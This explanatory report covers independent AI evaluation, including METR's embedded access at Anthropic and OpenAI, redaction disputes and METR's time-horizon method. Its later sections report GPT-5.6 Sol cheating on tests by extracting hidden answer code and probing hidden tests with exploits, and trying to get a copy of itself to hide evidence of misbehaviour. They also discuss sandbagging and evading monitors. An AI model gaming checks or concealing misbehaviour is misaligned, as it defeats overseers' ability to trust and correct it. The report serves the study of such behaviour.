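The assessment covered whole companies, so METR could repeat it at regular intervals without waiting for a new model. The companies could comment on the draft, but METR did not need their approval. METR made minor edits in response, for accuracy or to add information. Under some earlier arrangements, it had needed a company's approval to publish an evaluation.

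A company could still keep bad news out of the report by removing or anonymising its own non-public information. METR would point this out only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgement. Some details that supported METR's main claims were removed without any note to readers.

A company could also withdraw unannounced at any time before it approved information for publication. Since the private reports came first, it could apparently read METR's findings about itself before deciding whether to stay. Readers therefore can't tell from the list of four participants whether a fifth company withdrew. If companies with bad results were more likely to leave, the report would make the industry look safer than it is. METR could fix this by naming the participants at the start, although some companies might then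 refuse to join.

METR admits that it offered the silent exit partly because it depends on good working relationships with developers. The same concern affected smaller decisions. METR set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

Leaving out a weak claim is ordinary caution. Avoiding comparisons between companies is a greater loss to readers, because a company with poor safeguards has less reason to improve them if nobody can identify it. METR stands by its conclusions but wants future assessments to have clearer standards for disclosure. A reader commented under METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

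### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with negotiations over the details told Reuters, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's position had apparently softened with some evaluators. Anthropic replied that the claim about strict control did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew had control over their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators.

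Anthropic announced the arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

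Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access, of which METR has the highest.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named |
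|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions that the evaluator may publicly challenge | None |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. A trial period is reasonable, since Anthropic can't know in advance whether a new evaluator will keep its secrets. But SecureBio might worry that a harsh review would hurt its chances of getting that access and freedom.

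Accounts differ on whether METR's team can see customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. CNA reports that all three are off limits. UA.News says Anthropic can have them removed from METR's publications, which would mean that METR can see them. The difference matters most for architecture, because a model's design can determine whether it reasons in words or in streams of numbers that nobody can read, which affects whether anyone could catch it planning something harmful. An evaluator that knows the design but can't publish it can still say whether it has concerns.

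On 14 October, METR published its own proposals, including private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about limits on access. It told Reuters that its report on Anthropic would describe "the scope, access, and other limitations" of the work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

### What Anthropic removed from a METR report

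On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the work had begun well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic had no veto over publication, but it could redact any non-public information, which seems broader than the narrow categories in the October arrangement. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing information.

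In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR published this conclusion freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing secrets. A year earlier, it had judged Anthropic's redactions to the sabotage report justified on balance and accurately marked.

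Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show competitors how to achieve it and increase the risks METR worries about. This argument is serious, but it also matches Anthropic's commercial interest. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that the company was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. Outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more, because both lead to the same redactions.

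The redactions did not stop METR from publishing criticism of Anthropic, but they took away most of readers' ability to check it. In a companion review, METR wrote that the company's public August risk report understated how fast its progress was accelerating. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

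Brundage and colleagues accept this trade-off in their plan for audits. But as a developer removes more evidence, more depends on the evaluator's judgement, and the evaluator's social ties to the developer matter more. A second evaluator with the same access but different ties could help by saying whether it agreed. None of the other evaluators that Anthropic named in October had METR's level of access.

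### Accenture's paid role and the evaluators' letter

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was a business partner, Accenture, whose AI subsidiary Faculty will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture's share would average $200 million a year, nearly 12 times the budget of the 30-person evaluator in the previous section.

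For now, Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, an "issuer-pays" arrangement in which the company being evaluated pays the evaluator, whereas METR pays for its own work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic gave urgency as the reason and said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Accenture can offer many more staff than a nonprofit and knows how large organisations use AI.

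On the day of the announcement, 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 200 people had signed it by mid-October. They want every frontier developer to meet five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. No frontier developer owns or governs them, they have no other significant commercial business with one, and their pay does not depend on their findings.
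- Each company embeds several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- Evaluators are open about their methods, findings and access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company can redact only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and only within a time limit.
- Companies do not retaliate over unflattering results, and evaluators have funding that would survive a dispute.
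- Evaluators get the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and others.

The letter doesn't mention Accenture, but Accenture's other business with Anthropic appears to break the first condition. The signatories would accept a paid consultancy that sold nothing else to the industry, because they object only to payment that depends on the results. Several signatories run organisations that compete for this work, including Transluce, Vals AI and Apollo's fellow evaluators in the forum's network, so the rule would also keep out a much larger rival. The rule is still sensible, because a consultancy that could lose a profitable partnership has an obvious reason to soften a report.

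Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who writes about technology, doubts that the letter's organisers meet their own standard. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces ties between the forum's 12 members, AI companies and effective altruist donors. For example, Page Hedley, the chief executive of the forum member Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and later ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled fund supports METR.

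Bak-Coleman's second article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), is about AEF-1, a standard that the letter's signatories cite as an example of good terms. He objects that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator could be negotiating a large salary with the company they are assessing. He also argues that the standard can't stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation. The letter's ban on retaliation would not fully solve this, since a company that doesn't renew an agreement can give another reason. Agreements lasting several years would weaken the threat of losing access, and a legal right of access would weaken it further.

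### OpenAI's pledge, three dismissals and four contracts

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Anthropic's pledge on 12 September. About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

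Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He wrote that the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR "was my job". Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The three believe that OpenAI used a pretext to punish them for speaking out about safety or for working with outsiders. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, they urged the company to keep working with external researchers.

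OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for violating clear policies on sensitive information. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes the company as describing a "significant breach of trust". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. OpenAI agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter and repeated its commitment to outside evaluators.

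Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. Both could be partly true, since a researcher might break a confidentiality rule while doing work that managers already disliked. The dismissals could make evaluation harder whatever the reason for them. An embedded evaluator learns a lot from employees who volunteer information, and OpenAI's employees now have a reason to keep quiet. The open letter's condition on retaliation protects evaluators but not the staff who talk to them. Written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would protect employees who follow them and make real leaks easier to prove.

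On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Depending on the evaluation, the four get access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. The first assessments cover models during training and internal use.

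Apollo has published the most detail. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months and write two reports. They will assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

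Apollo also can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from the publication of rumours and mistakes, but it also makes it hard to publish an employee's account of an undocumented problem, the kind an outsider is least likely to discover from records.

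In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge, because the evaluators have less access to some resources than employees do. He points out that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord on AI, a voluntary agreement with weaker terms, and did not mention the pledge. OpenAI described this as a first phase, so it may still expand access. For now, METR's arrangement at Anthropic appears to come closer to what both companies promised.

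### Why developers limit access, and what might help

Developers have three main reasons for secrecy. Details of a model's weaknesses or dangerous abilities could help criminals. Information about training methods and computing power could help competitors. Customers' conversations contain private information that neither the developer nor the evaluator has the right to publish. Anthropic gives the first two as reasons for showing evaluators information it can't make public.

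Embedded evaluators make the second worry worse because they may later work at a rival. According to the Reuters story, the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Having employees watched in this way would discourage them from speaking frankly, and it conflicts with METR's request for private interviews. The ban on working at two developers at once is easier to accept if it applies to individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, METR could not work with both Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time, and no similar organisation could compare them.

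A developer can let evaluators read its secrets in a secure room on its own premises, on machines that block copying. Anthropic took a step in this direction by having METR's team use company hardware. A secure room reduces the risk of theft and accidental leaks, a real concern after METR's security incidents. Developers also need confidentiality agreements, because people can remember what they read, and a secure room doesn't settle what the evaluator may publish.

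**Arbitration.** When METR disagrees with a redaction at Anthropic, it can object publicly but can't show readers the redacted passage. An arbitrator could read the passage in confidence and decide within a week or two whether publishing it would cause real harm. The arbitrator would need technical knowledge and no ties to either party, and such people are hard to find. The contract would also have to bind the developer to the decision. For trade secrets, the arbitrator could order a delay instead of permanent removal, since a training method that is valuable today may be common knowledge in two years.

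**Mutual privacy techniques.** Sometimes the developer doesn't want to hand over its model, and the evaluator doesn't want the developer to see its test questions, as in the dispute over FrontierMath. A secure enclave can keep both private. It is a protected part of a computer that can run a program without letting the machine's owner read the data inside. The developer loads the model in encrypted form, the evaluator loads the questions, and both inspect the program that will combine them. The enclave then releases only the scores, with a cryptographic proof of which program it ran.

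This works best for tests with fixed questions and clear answers. It doesn't help an evaluator explore a model freely or interview an engineer. The proof alone also can't show that the model in the enclave is the one the developer uses elsewhere. To show that, the developer would have to publish a digital fingerprint of the model and prove that its other systems run the same model.

Anthropic let three outside research institutions design and run their own studies of how people use Claude. They used a tool that analyses patterns across millions of conversations while protecting users' privacy. Anthropic also ran a privacy audit on the data it shared. The researchers could choose their own questions, which they can't do when they rely on a company's published analyses, but they still had to trust that Anthropic's tool summarised the conversations correctly.

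**Legal protection.** Developers' terms of service often forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, even though a serious test may require them. Researchers who make such attempts without an agreement with the developer can lose their accounts or face a lawsuit. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers offer a safe harbour, promising not to sue people who do research in good faith and report dangerous flaws responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. If a company suspended an account anyway, the decision would be reviewed independently.

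A developer could reasonably worry that criminals would call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants, so that the developer doesn't have to choose its own critics. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal law against hacking. But a company can still sue or close an account, and the policy covers tests for security flaws more clearly than tests for bias or deception. A safe harbour would mostly help people who test public models, because it can't compel a developer to give anyone access to an unreleased one.

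### Whether six people can examine a frontier developer

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the bank examiners whom regulators station in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. Large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate and can draw on decades of practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some risks unreviewed.

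METR's November assessment gives a rough idea of what a small team can do. It included about 15 interviews and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 27 weeks of one person's work for one main subject. Six people who each work 46 weeks a year have 276 weeks in total, enough for about ten assessments of that size. They could examine several important risks each year, but not everything the company does.

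No auditor reads everything, and a sample can be enough if the problem is common. Suppose Anthropic had wrongly dismissed 1% of its internal incident reports. A team that read 50 reports at random would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one of them, and a team that read 300 would have about a 95% chance. Six people could read that many. They would probably miss a single disastrous decision in thousands, though, unless an employee told them where to look. The calculation assumes that the team draws its own sample. A company that chose the reports could leave the bad ones out.

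Small teams also do useful work in other industries. American nuclear plants usually have about two resident inspectors, and Bak-Coleman notes in his criticism of the open letter that embedded evaluation borrows from this arrangement. But the inspectors check the plant against detailed rules and can call in specialists from a large regulator. METR's team has few agreed rules to check Anthropic against and has to develop many of its methods during the work.

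Bank examiners also have legal powers that METR lacks. An American bank has some say in which agency supervises it, since it can choose a national or a state charter, but it can't refuse to show the examiners its records or end their visits, and the regulator can order it to fix what they find. METR does have more freedom to publish. American bank examiners' reports and ratings are generally confidential, so the public relies on the regulator to act on them. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, and its influence depends largely on what it can publish, so redactions are more damaging than they would be in banking. Hiring more evaluators would answer Krell's objection about numbers, but Anthropic would still choose them and decide how long they stay.

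## How evaluators measure what a model can do

Even with full access and the right to publish, an evaluator still has to turn a broad question, such as whether AI agents could carry out long technical projects alone, into tasks that a model can pass or fail, and then turn the results into a number with a margin of error. METR's time horizon measure is a good example of this process because METR publishes its data and code, and because the measure had serious problems in 2026.

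### Choosing the capability and the tasks

Many benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, which is a poor measure of what the model could do at work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. The leading models at the time, such as OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of around 110 minutes.

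The horizon doesn't measure how long a model can work by itself. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model with a two-hour horizon might take only 20 minutes to finish, or fail, a task that takes a person two hours.

The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. Each task must also be a single coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complicated system may count as a long task, since each repair can reveal a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before.

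Tasks need maintenance too. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, it removed 15 old tasks and updated 53. Some of these had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, and others were easy to pass by cheating.

### Timing skilled people

METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours instead of two and a half.

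These people are new to the task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need far less time.

Long tasks are the hardest to time, because METR has to find people willing to spend days on them, and some of those people will fail. In the January collection, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks expected to take eight hours or more, and the other 26 relied on estimates. The figures for the most capable models therefore depend most on the least reliable human times.

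METR's method treats human times as exactly known and ignores people's failed attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much these assumptions matter by reanalysing METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the margins of error by 14%. Counting people's failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because tasks look quicker than they are when only successful attempts count. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3.

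The growth rate was much more stable, with the doubling time for horizons changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that doubles every model's horizon leaves the growth rate unchanged. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, the hardest tasks would look shorter than they are, and progress would look slower than it was. AI wrote nearly all the code for the reanalysis, so it would be worth having someone else check it.

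### Running the model and reading the transcripts

A language model by itself only produces text. To test it as an agent, METR connects it to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and returns the results of its actions. METR first tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a suitable scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. Evaluators call this work elicitation. They use separate tasks for the real test to avoid tuning the scaffold to it.

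The model then attempts each test task six times, within limits on time and the amount of text it can use. The attempts are repeated because the same model may succeed once and fail the next time. The whole test takes around 1,000 runs. In theory they could finish in a day, but the process typically takes at least one or two weeks because equipment fails and some tasks need repairs.

A program scores the results, and METR then uses language models, keyword searches and staff to look for runs in which the model may have cheated. Several people review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the scores. METR also checks whether the model ran out of its text allowance, since it might have succeeded with a larger one.

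### The formula behind the time horizon

METR now has a human time for each task and a record of the model's successes and failures. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR uses these to fit a logistic regression, a curve that predicts the probability of success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

- P is the probability that the model completes the task.
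- t is how long the task takes a skilled person.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon, in the same units as t.
- β (beta) is the slope, which sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer.
- e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718.
- log₂ counts doublings, so log₂ 8 is 3 because 1 doubled three times is 8.

The difference between the two logarithms is the number of doublings between the task's length and the model's horizon. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than a four-hour horizon. If the task's length equals the horizon, the difference is zero and P is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match the model's results.

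Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. To find its 80% horizon, set P to 0.8 and rearrange the formula:

1. The slope times the number of doublings must equal the natural logarithm of 0.8 / 0.2, which is about 1.386.
2. Dividing 1.386 by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings.
3. Two to the power of 2.31 is about 4.96, so the task must be 4.96 times shorter than the 50% horizon.
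4. Four hours is 240 minutes, and 240 / 4.96 is about 48 minutes.

The same curve gives the model's chance of success at any other length.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

Real models can have flatter curves. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. These figures imply a slope of about 0.4, which would reduce the hypothetical model's 80% horizon from 48 minutes to 22 while leaving its 50% horizon at 4 hours. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a model therefore needs both figures.

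Even an 80% success rate is too low for many jobs. The hypothetical model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 71 seconds or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

A model with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length can still succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks lasting between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

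### Stating the uncertainty

METR calculates a confidence interval for a model's horizon by bootstrapping. It draws tasks and runs at random from its results, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. For example, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

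Changing the tasks can also change the estimate. When METR switched to the larger collection, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. Most of the new estimates were within the old intervals, but the trend became steeper, as the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that March, so these figures are not its final ones, and the exact speed of the trend is much less certain than its direction.

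### Models that outgrow the tasks

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't. The original collection had no tasks longer than 16 hours, and even the new one has relatively few that recent models fail. If a model solves nearly everything, METR has almost no data on where its success would drop.

METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. But the interval was too wide for Lee to tell whether progress had sped up, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy."

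On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. At this level, a few failures on long tasks can determine where the interval ends. Most of those tasks also have only estimated human times, so comparing two models above the limit is largely guesswork.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

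Cheating caused a different problem in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same type of scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in another it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

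METR's estimate of the model's horizon depended almost entirely on what it did with these runs.

| How METR scored cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

None of these rules gives the right answer. Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly without the shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do, and produces a horizon of nearly seven working weeks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. Excluding the runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the top of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, more than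 five years of full-time work.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion was probably reasonable, but it rested partly on the developer's own tests.

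Evaluators can close the loopholes and run the tasks again. They can also give clearer instructions, since METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. But a more capable model may find loopholes that its testers missed, and the testers may not notice when it uses them. The cheating is also useful evidence, since a model that exploits flaws in a test may do the same with flawed checks on its work in real use.

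### Newer ways to measure progress

When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 that September, it asked narrower questions: whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR had access for 10 business days, half the time an independent evaluation often needs according to the AEF-1 standard. It used five tasks, including a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments and a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

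The speedrun suits strong models because it has no fixed pass mark, so they can keep improving on the record. METR had already used it to measure the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first results. METR estimated that people work about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then let six models spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5.5 achieved a real gain of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, but the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The human figure comes from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates, so the human timing problem affects this measure too.

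METR published its next major update on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

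Developers can train models intensively on coding and maths because a computer can check the answers. Training them to choose a good research question is harder, so progress on the time horizon may be weak evidence of that ability. Testing judgement also makes scoring more subjective. METR's staff know what makes an evaluation useful to METR, but other experts might have marked the models' designs differently.

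*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot METR published ten days later, measured people and AI working together. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because assignment was random, the difference is less likely to be due to one group having better researchers. But the pilot covered only one task, and because it compared two AI models, it can't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

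### Tidy tasks and real work

Even an accurate test result may not predict how a model performs in use. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, while people at work often deal with colleagues, half-remembered decisions and changing goals. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks. Their performance also dropped substantially when METR judged all of their work instead of relying on automatic scoring. Code that passes every automatic test can still need a lot of work before anyone could use it.

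Results also vary between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use, and found that horizons grew at broadly similar rates but differed greatly in length. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a model with a 12-hour horizon in software may have a much shorter or longer one in law or medicine.

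Data from inside AI companies suggest that agents perform much worse in real work than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentary from November 2026, estimates from the companies' published figures that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projecting METR's trend forward would give task lengths 33 times as long as the OpenAI estimate and 41 times as long as the Google estimate at the same success rate.

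Part of this gap comes from the way METR measures human time. The commentator accepts that an expert in the field might work up to ten times faster than the people METR times, and adjusting for that would reduce the gap to three or four times. The projection also relies on a rough link between horizons and another index of AI capability, and the OpenAI figure includes the commentator's own adjustment for vague requests and faulty tools. The exact size of the gap is therefore doubtful, but it would still be unwise to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to a model.

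Evaluators can test models on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Evaluators can easily obtain tasks from their own work, and their staff can judge the results, but research at Epoch isn't typical of most jobs.

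Surveys can cover more kinds of work but are less reliable. METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed the value of their work in early 2026, and the median answer was that AI had made it 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR doubts the effect is that large, with good reason, since programmers in its earlier randomised trial overestimated how much AI helped them.

### Models that recognise tests

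A model may behave differently if it can tell someone is testing it. It might hide bad behaviour, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which evaluators call sandbagging. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason extensively about its test environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

More realistic tests may help, but reading the model's private reasoning is more direct. METR (2025) studied whether models' written reasoning reveals when they use a clue. When a model had to reason in writing to use the clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect this from the text. Such monitoring may therefore catch complicated deceptions, which probably require written reasoning, but it could miss simple ones, since a model might recognise a familiar kind of test without writing anything down.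 METR has also released MALT, a collection of examples of cheating, sandbagging and similar behaviour, which others can use to check whether their monitors work.

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught the misbehaviour. METR warned that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. The difficulty with this argument is that both good and bad behaviour can be grounds for concern. METR's solution is to examine how the developer trains and monitors its models, which a test before release can't do.

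### Weak elicitation and changed versions

If a model fails a test, the tester may have used it badly. METR saw a mild case when it moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, which the AI Security Institute developed. On the same tasks, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria, and o3's estimated time horizon was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect. The difference almost disappeared on the larger task collection, so the choice of software was not a major problem here. But tests could underestimate models by far more if those models need an unusual scaffold or much more computing power.

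Evaluators try several scaffolds, check for avoidable failures and ask developers for advice. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its own coding tool. Even so, a failed test can show only that one team didn't get the model to succeed in the time it had. Users have longer to experiment and may find a better method months after release.

The tested model may also differ from the released one. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final version and a "railfree" one, presumably with fewer restrictions. Testing both is useful because the public version may refuse a task that it could do if someone bypassed its safeguards. Evaluators can repeat the test after an important update, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend.

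Evaluators can't always repeat old tests. In January, METR recalculated only 14 of its 33 earlier estimates, partly because some of the models were no longer publicly available. Developers could solve this problem by keeping retired models available to evaluators.

### Where independence helps and where it doesn't

Independence helps most when evaluators have to choose what to report. A developer would have had a reason to publish the 270-hour figure for GPT-5.6 Sol to impress customers, or the 11.3-hour figure to reassure regulators. METR published all three values and said it trusted none of them. Its policy is to publish any horizon it has confidence in once a model is public, whatever the result. It doesn't measure every model, though. Its results page, with updates recorded up to May 2026, listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published horizon.

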